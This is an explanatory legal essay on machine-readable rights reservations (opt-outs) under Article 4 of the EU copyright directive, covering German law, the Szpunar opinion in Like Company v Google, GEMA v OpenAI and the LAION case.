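# Machine-readable rights reservation for AI training under European copyright law

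## The mining exception and the right to switch it off

European copyright law lets anyone copy works for text and data mining ("mining" for short), which means running software over text, images or data to find patterns, trends and correlations. AI developers rely on this rule when they copy web pages and pictures to train their models. A rightholder (the author, or whoever now holds the relevant rights) who objects has to say so, and for works online the law expects the objection to be machine-readable, meaning in a form that software can process. Such an objection withdraws the work from the rule and is called a machine-readable rights reservation. Lawyers often call it an opt-out.

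Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) contains both the mining exception and the right to switch it off. Legislators adopted the directive more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and courts are still working out how it applies to AI. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the leading case in September 2026. The EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what EU law means, has not yet ruled on its first generative AI case. In that case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser whose opinion does not bind the judges, took the view that the exception generally permits training large language models, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

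### How web data reaches a model

A website, or site, is a collection of material that an operator publishes under one domain name, such as example.org. Each item on it has an address (a URL), such as example.org/photos/bridge.jpg. A file is a single unit of stored data, such as a photograph, a PDF or a text document. A page is what a reader sees in the browser window. It usually consists of several files, one with the text and layout and others with the pictures, each at its own address. To get a file, the browser sends a request to its address, and the computer that hosts the site sends back a response using HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange data. The HTTP response has a body, which is the file, and headers, which are short lines of information about the file that software reads but readers normally don't see.

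Images have their own web addresses, so a program can download a photograph without opening the page that displays it. The program then does not receive any notice on that page, which causes a good deal of legal trouble.

The route from the web to a model has four steps.

1. A crawler, a program that fetches pages and files automatically, works through a list of addresses and requests each one. Many sites publish a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which addresses they may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, as Rendle, Archer and colleagues (2025), in *A Thousand Times No*, point out.
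2. The crawler's operator stores what comes back.
3. Software sorts the stored copies, throws out those that are damaged, duplicated or unsuitable, and converts the rest to a uniform format. The result is a dataset.
4. The developer feeds the dataset through the model in small batches. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that its predictions improve.

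Different parties often carry out different steps. The Federal Court of Justice described an example in the press release behind *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), published by CEPIC, a trade association of picture agencies. LAION, a German non-profit association, started from an American dataset of image addresses and descriptions. It downloaded the images, used software to check whether each one matched its description, and dropped the poor matches. It then published the remaining 5.85 billion pairs of addresses and descriptions. The published dataset doesn't contain the images, so anyone who trains on them has to download them again. The same photograph can thus go through two rounds of copying, at different times and by unconnected parties.

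### Why copying for training needs permission

Copyright gives authors a set of exclusive rights, and the relevant one here is the right of reproduction, or making copies. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) starts from Article 2 of an older directive, 2001/29/EC, which covers "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". This definition is broad enough to include copies in a computer's memory or on a disk, and copies of only part of a work.

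The first three steps all produce copies of this kind. Hamburg's Higher Regional Court, the appeal court in the LAION case, treated the download of a single preview image as a reproduction. Storage and conversion create further copies. Recital 8 of the 2019 directive gives the example of a miner who copies data to normalise them. Under the same recital, the miner needs the rightholder's authorisation where no exception applies. Recitals are the numbered explanations before a directive's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not rules themselves.

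Scholars disagree about the fourth step. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training is not as such reproduction, because a language model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix the author's protected expression. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that training may well involve reproduction. Szpunar, who looks separately at the stages before training, training itself and the finished model, also concludes that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction. The disagreement matters less for reservations, because even if Bonadio is right, somebody has to copy the works to collect them before the model can process them. Bonadio also accepts that if training does involve temporary copies, Article 4 permits them unless there is a valid reservation.

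Some mining needs no permission. Recital 9 mentions the mining of mere facts, which copyright does not protect, and mining that makes no copies. It also mentions an older exception for temporary copies. That exception covers only copies that are transient or incidental and form an essential part of a technical process. They must also serve only a network transmission or a lawful use and have no independent economic significance. A dataset that a developer keeps on disk and reuses is hard to describe as transient.

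Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* recounts that some scholars wanted to read the reproduction right more narrowly, so that it covered only uses of "the work as the work" and left mining outside copyright altogether. The legislature preferred an express exception, for legal certainty. The European Commission's first draft covered only research, and the general exception was added later. Because the legislature chose an exception, mining is a restricted act that the directive permits, and that permission can carry conditions.

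### Article 4, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires member states to allow "reproductions and extractions of lawfully accessible works and other subject matter" for mining. "Other subject matter" means things protected by copyright's neighbouring rights, such as press publications, and "extractions" refers to the separate right that EU law gives to database makers. Article 2(2) defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information. Paragraph 1 does not restrict who may mine or why, so a company may do it for profit, but it covers only copying and extracting, not publishing the copies. A dataset of links, like LAION's, raises fewer difficulties here than a dataset of pictures would.

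The miner must have lawful access to the works it copies. Recital 14, which concerns the research exception, includes access through subscriptions, open access licences and content freely available online, and recital 18 confirms that works available to the public online can qualify under Article 4 too. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, a German trade report, says that Szpunar would exclude manifestly illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, as well as access that depends on breaking technical protection. A simple prohibition in a site's terms of use does not seem to make access unlawful. The photo agency in the LAION case had forbidden automated programs on its website, but the Hamburg appeal court still regarded the picture as lawfully accessible and treated the prohibition as a possible reservation under paragraph 3. Lawful access and the absence of a valid reservation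 are separate conditions, and a miner must meet both.

Under paragraph 2, the miner may keep the copies for as long as mining requires, with no fixed period. The text does not settle how this applies to a developer who trains one model after another on the same dataset. The developer can argue that the need continues, and a rightholder can argue that it ended with the first model.

Under paragraph 3, the exception applies only if the use "has not been expressly reserved by their rightholders in an appropriate manner ...". Much of this wording is disputed. "Expressly" seems to rule out a reservation that a miner would have to infer. "By their rightholders" leaves unclear whether a photo agency can reserve the use on a photographer's behalf. "Such as" suggests that means other than machine-readable ones could also be appropriate.

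Recital 18 is stricter than the article, which gives machine-readable means only as an example. Under the recital, they are the "only" appropriate means for content online. But the recital is looser about what counts as machine-readable, since it includes "metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service". Metadata are data about a work, such as a field in an image file that names its owner, and software reads them easily. Terms and conditions are usually prose written for people. Whether prose can be machine-readable is the central dispute in this field, and the courts have not settled it. For works that are not online, a contract or a unilateral declaration is enough under the recital.

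Paragraph 4 leaves the research exception in Article 3 untouched.

### The research exception beside it

Article 3 permits the same technical activity to a smaller group, on stronger terms.

| | Article 3 (research exception) | Article 4 exception |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
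| Access to the work | Lawful | Lawful |
| Keeping the copies | For research, including later checks of the results, with appropriate security | As long as mining requires |
| Effect of a reservation | None | Removes the work from the exception |
| Contract that forbids the mining | Unenforceable | The directive does not override it |

The last row comes from Article 7, which makes contract terms unenforceable if they contradict Articles 3, 5 or 6 but does not list Article 4. Article 7 also subjects both exceptions to the three-step test, under which an exception may apply only in certain special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and may not unreasonably harm the rightholder's legitimate interests.

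A reservation has no effect on research mining, so it matters who counts as a research organisation. The definition covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose main goal is research, provided that they work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all their profits in research or pursue a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. It excludes a body if a company has decisive influence over it and also gets preferential access to its results. Partnerships with industry are otherwise acceptable, and recital 11 encourages them. A publisher can take proportionate steps to protect the security of its servers against a university's crawler, but it cannot refuse the mining itself.

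### How Germany wrote the two articles into its law

A directive requires member states to achieve a result, and each state then writes its own legislation. Germany did so in 2021. The Federal Ministry of Justice provides the wording in English in the *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965), and two sections matter most here.

Section 44b contains the general exception. It defines mining as the automated analysis of one or more digital or digitised works to gather information, and it permits anyone to reproduce lawfully accessible works for that purpose. The miner must delete the copies once they are no longer needed for mining. Under subsection 3, the permission applies only if the rightholder has not reserved the right, and for works available online a reservation is "effective only if it is made in a machine-readable format". The German legislature thus put the strict version from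 recital 18 into the statute and dropped the directive's "such as". Austria stayed closer to the directive: according to JUSLINE's *§ 42h UrhG Text- und Data-Mining*, its provision mentions machine-readable means only as an example (*etwa*) of an appropriate reservation. On the face of the two statutes, an online notice that people can understand but software cannot read has no effect in Germany and might still have some in Austria. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether the directive allows that difference.

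Section 60d contains the research exception. It adopts the definition and the permission from section 44b but not subsection 3, so a reservation does not affect it. The exception covers research organisations, libraries, museums, archives, and individual researchers who pursue non-commercial purposes. Those who work non-commercially may share their copies with a defined circle of collaborators. Section 60g prevents rightholders from excluding the permission by contract. Hochschule Kaiserslautern (2021), a university of applied sciences, explained that Germany had allowed research mining since 2018 and that the reform removed the duty to pay for it. Mining for other purposes also became free, and the university gave the training of commercial AI as an example.

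Publishing or exploiting an adaptation of a work normally requires the author's consent, but section 23 exempts purely technical changes made for permitted mining. Resizing images or converting texts to a common format would presumably qualify.

### What a valid reservation does

A reservation removes the permission to mine a work, so the ordinary exclusive right of reproduction applies again. Suppose a newspaper publishes its articles free of charge online and attaches a valid reservation against mining. A commercial developer who copies the articles into a training dataset now needs a licence or another applicable exception, and without either the copying infringes copyright. The newspaper can ask a court to forbid the copying, as the photographer in the LAION case has done. A university laboratory may still mine the same articles under Article 3. Under recital 18, the reservation does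 not affect other uses, such as ordinary reading.

A crawler that ignores the reservation can still fetch the articles unless the newspaper also blocks it by technical means, which the recital allows. The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations.

The legislature also wanted to preserve a licensing market. Under Recital 18, rightholders should remain able to license uses that fall outside the research exception, and they would have little to license if Article 4 permitted the same copying for free without an opt-out. Once rightholders have validly reserved their rights, a commercial developer must either agree terms with them or leave the work out of the dataset.

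## Which uses a reservation can stop

A reservation can stop only a use that depends on the permission in Article 4. Research mining under Article 3 does not depend on it. Other uses fall outside Article 4 and need a licence whether or not the rightholder has reserved anything. How much reservations matter for AI therefore depends on whether training a model is mining. If it is, a developer may copy lawfully accessible works unless their authors have reserved their rights. If it isn't, the developer needs each author's permission, so nobody has to opt out, and many authors would be better off.

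### Whether training is mining

The argument that training is mining starts from the directive's definition of mining as automated analysis. A trained language model's parameters capture how words occur together, and those regularities look very much like the "patterns, trends and correlations" in the definition. On this view, a developer who assembles and prepares text for training copies it for the purpose of mining, and Article 4 covers the copies.

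One objection is that training involves more than analysis. Managing IP's *AI chatbots and copyright* accepts that mining is relevant to training but says that training is not only mining. A historian who mines newspaper archives for early reports of a disease produces a finding about the newspapers, whereas a developer who trains on the same archives produces a system that has learned to write articles from the way the journalists wrote.

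In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a case about song lyrics, the Munich regional court (LG München I) took a wide view of what counts as information. It included abstract rules of syntax, common terms and relationships of meaning, as well as word choice, range of expression and repetition. A model may absorb all of these from its training data. This view is generous to developers, since it covers how a text is written as well as what it reports, but the court did not extend it to whole texts.

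The definition of text and data mining covers "any" analytical technique, and the information generated "includes but is not limited to" patterns, trends and correlations. Nothing in it restricts what the miner may later do with the results, so a developer can argue that a model's ability to write prose has no bearing on whether its training was analysis. The drawback of this interpretation is its breadth. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), if the Court of Justice adopts it, Article 4 will govern virtually all automated reading of the open web. Whether a use is lawful would then depend on how clearly rightholders had reserved their rights.

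Opinions also differ on whether the legislature foresaw such uses. The Munich judges concluded from a European Commission communication of April 2018, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, that the EU legislature knew data was used to train models. The German legislature's explanation of section 44b expressly names machine learning as a basic technology for AI. The judges added that the exception would apply even if the EU legislature had not known, because recital 3 calls for future-proof rules and recital 18 presents mining as a way to develop new applications and technologies. This shows that legislators knew about machine learning, but it is much weaker evidence that they foresaw chatbots competing with their own training texts, which hardly anyone was discussing in 2018.

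Later legislation gives developers firmer support. The AI Act's duty to respect reservations would make little sense if training fell outside Article 4 altogether. According to CEPA, a think tank, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has insisted that the mining exception covers training. CEPA also reports that the European Parliament is exploring whether to force developers to take licences. Italy has gone further, amending its copyright statute in September 2025 to permit copying for mining by AI models, "including generative AI", under its existing mining provisions. Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer group, reads this as a clarification and not as a new exception. The law shows how one member state understands the directive, but a national statute cannot settle what EU law means.

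### The three-step test

Even if training fits the definition, the exception must also satisfy the three-step test. Szpunar examined each step and found that none calls for a narrower reading of the exception. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* reaches the opposite conclusion for generative uses, arguing that a model's output can take over the function of the works it learned from.

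An exception must apply only in certain special cases. Article 4 may not meet this condition because it is open to anyone for any purpose, especially if it also covers most machine reading of the web. However, it permits copying for only one kind of activity, with limits on access and storage.

Normal exploitation, the ways rightholders ordinarily earn money from their works, is harder to assess. Some publishers already sell licences for AI training. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) collects the opinion's statements about markets. Two of them help rightholders, namely that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. A publisher could argue from these alone that free training plainly conflicts with normal exploitation. The usual reply is that rightholders can sell a licence for any use the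 law restricts, so if losing a possible fee were always a conflict, no exception would survive.

Unlike most exceptions, Article 4 lets a rightholder reserve the use and then sell training licences. How well this protects the rightholder's market depends on how well the reservations work. If a photographer validly reserves a picture on her own website but the picture also circulates on forty others, a reservation that does not follow the picture to those sites does little to protect her market.

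A model trained on crime novels can also write crime novels, which may sell in place of the originals without repeating a sentence of them. Szpunar's position is that copyright does not protect against competition as such. The disagreement is about whether the test covers only the copies in a training dataset or also what those copies make possible. The copies alone do little harm, because nobody reads the dataset instead of buying the book, but the harm could be large if the test covers both. The wording of the test does not settle the question.

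The last step forbids unreasonable prejudice to the rightholder, and whether authors are paid bears on whether the prejudice is unreasonable. Article 4 provides no payment. Szpunar observes that individual licences would carry considerable transaction costs and that a tariff may work better where such costs are high. Schrepel, who approaches the opinion from competition economics, objects that 18 of its 34 statements about markets cite no source, though several are standard economics. The conclusion that training passes the test may be correct, but there is little measurement of what training costs authors to support it.

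### What Szpunar advised in *Like Company v Google*

Like Company runs advertising-funded Hungarian web portals, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which publishes free articles about Lake Balaton. It sued Google over the use of its articles between June 2023 and May 2024 to train the language models behind the Gemini chatbot and in the chatbot's answers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the company confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles. It relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15(1) of the 2019 directive, a separate right over the online use of press publications by internet services.

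The Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. In those two, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025), which reproduces the questions, the court asked whether training a chatbot's language model by observing and matching patterns is an act of reproduction and, if so, whether Article 4 covers it when the works are lawfully accessible.

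Szpunar advised the Court to answer neither question. He saw no support for the assumption that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and he reasoned that training is not an online use of a press publication, so the right the company invokes does not cover it. The second reason is open to some doubt, because Article 4 lists the press publishers' right among the rights it limits, which suggests that at least some mining can fall within that right.

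He then addressed training anyway, for completeness. In his view, the mining exception generally permits it if access is lawful and the rightholder has not reserved the use. Cornelißen reports that he names robots.txt as a common way to make a reservation, along with Google-Extended, a label that site operators can use in that file to refuse the use of their content for Google's AI. Even a reservation in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it. He considers uniform standards ideal and thinks they are on their way. For rightholders who want to check whether a developer respected their reservation, he points to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires.

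The opinion is not binding, and Szpunar warned that he would sometimes express "a provisional view only" on the hypothetical matters. The judges often follow such opinions, but if they follow this one on admissibility, they will not decide whether training is mining, leaving that question for another case. They have begun to deliberate, and the Court has not announced a date for the judgment.

Some scholars would welcome a narrow judgment. In the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling*, the Society, a group of independent academics, called the reference factually unclear and urged the Court to be cautious. One of its concerns is that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals sell AI as a service while creators still lack a say and a fair share of the revenue.

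### Memorised works: *GEMA v OpenAI*

The Munich case concerned a use that rightsholders can stop without a reservation. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". The lyrics were in the training data of OpenAI's models 4 and 4o. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were, and received recognisable but altered versions. They had switched off online search in the customised chatbots they used, so the words had to come from the model.

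OpenAI tried to show that such results come from the user's instructions. It used a list of thirteen small tasks to get the chatbot to output two lines of "Atemlos" followed by two lines of another song. The judges considered this very different from GEMA's short questions. They also ruled out chance as an explanation, given how long and complex the lyrics are.

Their judgment of 11 November 2025 divides the making of a model into stages. In phase 1 the developer assembles the texts and converts them into a suitable format. The mining exception covers these copies because they serve only the later analysis and do not affect the author's economic interests. GEMA had not sued over them. In phase 2 the software analyses the texts, and copyright does not restrict the extraction of mere information. But the judges found that the models had gone beyond extracting information from these lyrics and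 had taken in the complete texts, an effect known as memorisation.

The judges treated the memorised lyrics as copies fixed in the model's parameters, even though nobody can point to where a song is stored and the parameters express only probabilities. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which legally counts as a copy although it discards much of the recording. Bonadio, who does not regard training itself as reproduction, would presumably reject the comparison. Unlike an MP3 player, which returns the same recording each time, ChatGPT produced versions that departed from the originals. The judges considered it enough that the model could generate recognisable versions of the lyrics.

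A copy inside the finished model is not made for the purpose of mining, because it does not serve any further analysis. The editorial headnote to the judgment is too broad, since it reads as if the exception never covered copying during training. The judges excluded only the copies in the model, and only where training reproduces works and does more than extract information from them.

GEMA had declared a reservation for its repertoire on its website and had pointed OpenAI's parent company to it in December 2023, but the claim about the models did not depend on the reservation. If Article 4 never permitted the memorised copy, there was no permission for a reservation to withdraw, and a lyricist who had reserved nothing could sue on the same ground.

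LG München I held that the exception does not cover training on protected works at all if developers cannot prevent memorisation with the current state of the art. The court also noted that research has found no comprehensive way to stop models from generating memorised content. Together, these passages could greatly narrow the exception, and they come close to contradicting the court's statement that training is covered in principle. A milder reading is possible because the judgment links memorisation to texts that appear on many websites, such as famous lyrics. A blog post published at only one address is less likely to be memorised.

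Part of the reasoning also looks weak. The judges supported their narrow reading with recital 17, which describes the harm to rightholders as minimal, but that remark concerns the exception for research organisations and is less relevant to Article 4.

Scholars' reactions to the judgment are mixed. Förster (2026) notes partial agreement in the German literature, and TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a first reaction, finds some of the reasoning helpful and some unconvincing. The judgment is not final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. The regional court has since ruled for GEMA again, this time against the AI music company Suno. Suno lost on most points at the end of July 2026, according to a dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *KI und Urheberrechte*, and has to pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage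 der Gema* (2026).

### Research mining that later serves companies

A research organisation may disregard a reservation even if a company later benefits from its work, unless that company's involvement disqualifies the organisation. In assessing LAION, the law firm Freshfields considers whether a company has influence over the association and privileged access to its work. Hamburg's regional court accepted the association as a research organisation, although Open Future's *LAION Round 2* points out that developers use LAION's dataset to train models.

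How much effect a reservation still has depends on what the research organisation passes on. For example, a photographer may have validly reserved the mining rights in a picture that a non-profit laboratory downloads for a study.

- If the laboratory publishes a list of links, a company that wants to train on the picture must download it again. That is a new copy, and unless the company is itself a research organisation it needs Article 4 for it. The reservation applies, provided that the company can still find it at the address in the list.
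- If the laboratory passes on the picture itself, it goes beyond Article 3, which permits copying and extraction but not distribution. The company would still need a legal basis for its own copy.
- If the laboratory trains a model and publishes the finished parameters, a company that runs the model makes no copy of the picture unless the model has memorised it. The reservation then has nothing to act on.

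The last route should worry rightholders most, since it is lawful as long as the training really is scientific research. A laboratory that trained a model mainly so that its sponsor could sell it would have trouble meeting that condition. Many cases could fall between that and genuine research, and Article 3 does not specify when publication for general use stops being research.

### Live retrieval for chatbot answers

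Chatbots also use works they were not trained on. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches the web after the user asks a question, fetches relevant pages and writes an answer from them. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, a reaction to the hearing in *Like Company*, criticised a line of questioning from Szpunar and argued that training and live retrieval need separate legal analysis. Szpunar's opinion did treat them separately, and the part he wants the Court to decide concerns retrieval.

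Unlike training, retrieval is an online use of a press publication, so the press publishers' right applies. In Szpunar's view, whether Google infringed it depends on whether the chatbot gained access unlawfully, such as by bypassing a paywall or an effective block on scraping, and whether the answer reuses an article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The bare facts remain free to use. The Court of Justice of the European Union adds in its press release that the provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken suitable measures against it.

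Like Company's own example may fail this test. It had published an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and a user asked Gemini for a summary. According to Rijo, the answer described a 25-metre pool and a public controversy, neither of which was in the article. Szpunar thought that the answer did not appear to infringe. Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026) presented the opinion as bad news for Google, which is true of the general rule on chatbots but less true of this example or the remarks on training.

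A reservation is not one of Szpunar's two factors. Silence also has a different meaning here than under Article 4, where a rightholder who says nothing has in effect allowed the mining. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open likewise consent to chatbots using them. A technical block, however, can decide the case. It is unclear whether robots.txt counts as an effective block for this purpose, since a crawler can ignore it.

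Publishers may hesitate to block bots at all. Szpunar notes that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose visibility in search results. He still believes that his reading leaves publishers in a strong bargaining position. Schrepel finds this hard to reconcile with the possible loss of visibility, because a publisher that blocks Google risks losing most of its readers, while Google can base its answers on another publisher's content.

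### Copying outside the European Union

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying that takes place there. If a developer downloads European newspapers onto servers in the United States and trains its model there, US law is the obvious one to apply to those copies. Under US law, the question is whether the copying is fair use, a general defence that two lower courts had applied to training by July 2025 (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Article 4 and its reservations would then be irrelevant to an infringement claim. A European rightholder might argue that the copying begins on a server in Europe, but it is doubtful how far that argument holds when the stored copy is elsewhere. If the Court of Justice treats the training questions as hypothetical, as Szpunar advises, it will probably leave this question open too.

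Territoriality is less of an obstacle to other claims. Szpunar considers that the press publishers' right can properly apply to Gemini's answers. The reasoning in *GEMA v OpenAI* also offers a way round the location of training, because OpenAI makes its models available from servers in Europe, including one site in Germany. If a model's parameters contain a song, there is a copy of the song in Germany, wherever the training took place. The AI Act takes another route for reservations themselves, and the IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* reads its copyright duty as applying wherever the provider trained the model.

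## Who can reserve rights, in what words and from when

Whether a developer may copy a work under Article 4 depends partly on what "machine-readable" means, but Article 4(3) also requires that the reservation be made "expressly" by the work's "rightholders". The directive defines neither "expressly" nor "rightholders", and it has no rule on how a reservation affects copies that already exist.

### Authors, licensees and platforms

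The simplest case is an author who owns the copyright and publishes the work herself. Publishers usually hold an exclusive licence, which lets them stop everyone else, sometimes including the author, from using the work in the licensed ways. If that licence covers digital copying, the publisher is almost certainly a rightholder too.

Some businesses also have rights of their own, such as the database right or the press publishers' right, and a miner needs permission or an exception for each right that covers the copying. An operator with a database right in its picture archive can therefore block the mining of a substantial part of the archive, even if the photographers have not reserved their rights. The press publishers' right gives a newspaper less control if Szpunar is correct that training is not an online use.

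Collecting societies can reserve rights for thousands of authors at once if the authors have given them the power. GEMA changed its standard contract for this purpose in May 2022. According to LG München I (2026), composers, heirs and music publishers signed additional agreements for the songs in GEMA's case against Suno, transferring the exclusive right to use the works in AI systems, including for training.

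It is disputed whether non-exclusive licensees can reserve rights. The photo agency in the LAION case held only a non-exclusive licence that it could pass on to customers, but LG Hamburg (2024), the regional court that first heard the case, regarded it as a rightholder, reasoning that the term covers anyone with rights derived from the author. In *Kneschke/LAION*, a commentary on the judgment, Hugenholtz (2025) objects that the EU legislature used "rightholder" for holders of copyright and neighbouring rights, not for their licensees. He would let a licensee reserve rights only with the author's authority.

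The disagreement made little difference in the LAION case, because the agency was selling the photographer's picture for him and the appeal court attributed its notice to him. It would matter to a scientist who sells pictures through an agency but is happy for anyone to mine them, since under LG Hamburg's reading the agency's notice could take her pictures out of the exception without her consent. Hugenholtz has the better argument, because a non-exclusive licence is normally a permission to use a work, while a reservation excludes others from using it. But miners cannot see the contract between author and agency, so a cautious one will respect the notice either way.

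A platform that hosts other people's works has a weaker claim. Suppose a photographer uploads a picture to a social network whose terms give the network a non-exclusive licence that it can pass on. On LG Hamburg's wording, the network might be able to reserve the right to mine her picture. But when the court considered whether the photographer in that case could rely on the agency's notice, it also stressed the agency's commercial role, since the agency decided in practice who could use the picture and how. A network that doesn't sell licences has no such role. In Hugenholtz's view, the network needs the user's authority, which it could probably get with a sentence in its terms. A company that only rents out server space usually has neither a licence to exploit the works nor any authority to speak for their authors.

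If the network's licence from a photographer allows it to license pictures for AI training, a developer that buys access relies on the licence and not on Article 4. A reservation on the photographer's profile then has no effect on that developer.

### When co-owners or copies disagree

The directive does not cover the case where one co-author wants to reserve rights and another does not. National law governs how co-authors exercise a joint copyright. In Germany, they must agree before anyone exploits the work, but each of them can take action against infringements. A reservation is closer to action against an infringer than to exploitation, because it keeps the exclusive right intact and authorises nobody to use the work. One co-author should therefore be able to declare it alone. The others may lose exposure, but they could not have licensed the mining without that co-author's agreement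 either.

The Suno judgment suggests how a missing co-author can limit enforcement. One of the three composers of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" had not signed GEMA's additional agreement. The other two authorised the society to seek an injunction. The court prohibited the use of all six songs in the case but awarded damages for only four, apparently excluding these two.

Copies of one work can also carry different signals. A photographer may reserve her rights on her own site and license the picture to a newspaper that publishes it without any notice. She can argue that her reservation applies everywhere because Article 4(3) refers to the use of a work rather than to each copy. A miner can answer that she must reserve her rights "in an appropriate manner", and that a notice on one site is not appropriate for a copy on another, where a crawler won't find the notice.

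The miner's argument is probably stronger in ordinary crawling, because machine-readable reservations are meant to let software respect them without a person researching each picture. The argument is much weaker if the developer actually knew about the reservation, or if software could look up the work in a reliable register.

Rightholders thus depend on their licensees. Rendle and colleagues report that copyright owners complained to the US Copyright Office that an owner who licenses a work needs every licensee to opt out properly and has no control over pirate sites. GEMA's 2023 terms for the online use of music address the first problem by obliging licensees to declare a mining reservation. On pirate sites, the rightholder may not need a reservation, because in Szpunar's view access there is not lawful.

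### What "expressly" requires

The agency's notice in the LAION case prohibited using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the website or its content for any purpose, such as downloading, indexing, scraping or caching. LAION objected that the notice mentioned neither mining nor reproduction.

LG Hamburg still considered the notice express. It required a rightholder to state the reservation in words, so that nobody has to infer it from conduct, and precisely enough that the content and the use it covers are beyond doubt. The appeal court did not insist on the term either. According to *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the law firm CMS's account of the ruling, the court reasoned that the notice generally prohibited automated evaluation of the site's content and that this covered LAION's automated download.

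A notice that forbids bots to download pictures for any purpose also forbids them to do so for mining, and it would be odd to require a separate sentence about mining. There are two grounds for doubt. Read literally, the notice also bans search engines, which most photo agencies want to attract, so its author may have been thinking of overloaded servers or of competitors copying the catalogue. It also regulates how visitors reach a website, whereas Article 4(3) concerns the use of works.

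The judges accepted the notice's general wording under "expressly", but it counted against the notice under "machine-readable". As Open Future points out, the appeal court noted that the notice did not name mining, so software would have had to interpret it to find out whether it excluded mining. A rightholder can avoid this problem by naming text and data mining, and preferably Article 4(3) as well.

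A notice may cover a whole website. The legal scholar Hamann argued that a blanket notice is not specific enough, but LG Hamburg replied that anyone can determine what "everything on this site" includes. Requiring a separate notice for each work would make reservations very expensive for an archive with millions of pictures.

The phrase "all rights reserved" is more doubtful. IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, maintains on its page *Reservations of Rights* that a general reservation covers all rights and uses, including use by AI platforms. The phrase does literally reserve everything, but it does not identify any particular use, as LG Hamburg's test requires. It has also appeared on books and websites for decades. If it were enough, a large share of published works would have opted out before Article 4 existed, and the exception would apply mainly to works without the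 phrase.

Article 4 permits mining unless the rightholder objects, so silence is not a reservation. A paywall is not one either, because subscribers have lawful access and may mine the articles unless the publisher has also reserved the use. Blocking crawlers without explanation does not reserve the use either, because a person who reaches the works lawfully has not been told anything about mining.

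### Reserving less than everything

Many rightholders object only to some mining. A publisher may welcome search engines but refuse to let its work be used to train chatbots, or may want to exclude only companies that haven't bought a licence. The agency's ban in the LAION case covered all automated access, so the Hamburg courts did not have to decide whether narrower reservations are valid.

The main argument for partial reservations is that the power to reserve all mining includes the power to reserve less. A publisher could reserve all mining and then grant the public a free licence for every purpose except AI training, which would have the same effect as reserving AI training alone. A rule against the narrower reservation would only force the publisher to write a second document. Some publishers would reserve everything instead, which would leave miners worse off. The German statute also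 fits this reading, since it allows the rightholder to reserve "uses" in the plural.

On balance, narrower reservations are probably valid, but there are two arguments against them. First, Article 4 permits a single activity, copying for mining, and "the use" in paragraph 3 could mean that entire activity, so that a rightholder must reserve all of it or none. Second, a power to refuse everyone does not always include a power to choose whom to refuse. For example, competition law may prohibit a dominant company from denying one rival what it gives to others. That is a good reason to check reservations against named companies for abuse, but it hardly shows that they are invalid under copyright law.

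A publisher that reserves only AI training takes some risk. If a court rejected partial reservations, it would have to decide whether "no AI training" reserves all mining or none, and the word "expressly" makes it hard to read the notice as covering uses the publisher did not mention. The publisher can avoid the problem by reserving all mining and licensing the uses it wants to allow.

The practical objection is more serious. Keller, who wrote the Open Future analysis, observes that mining has a definition in the directive, while many of the narrower concepts that a reservation might use have no meaning that everyone shares. Several common wishes run into this:

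- "No AI training" may or may not cover adapting an existing model with a few thousand documents, or training a spam filter.
- "No commercial use" would probably not have stopped LAION, which gives its dataset away, although companies may use that dataset for their own models.
- A reservation against one named company misses an independent collector whose copies the company later obtains. It also misses every company founded after the notice.

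A reservation that is valid in principle may still fail because no crawler can determine what it covers. Software that processes billions of web addresses cannot ask each publisher to clarify, as a person could.

### Reservations and contract terms

Unlike a contract, which binds only those who accept it, a reservation works against everyone, because it removes a permission that the law would otherwise give. Gauci (2025), in *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code*, describes it as a declaration of will, the lawyers' term for a statement meant to have legal consequences.

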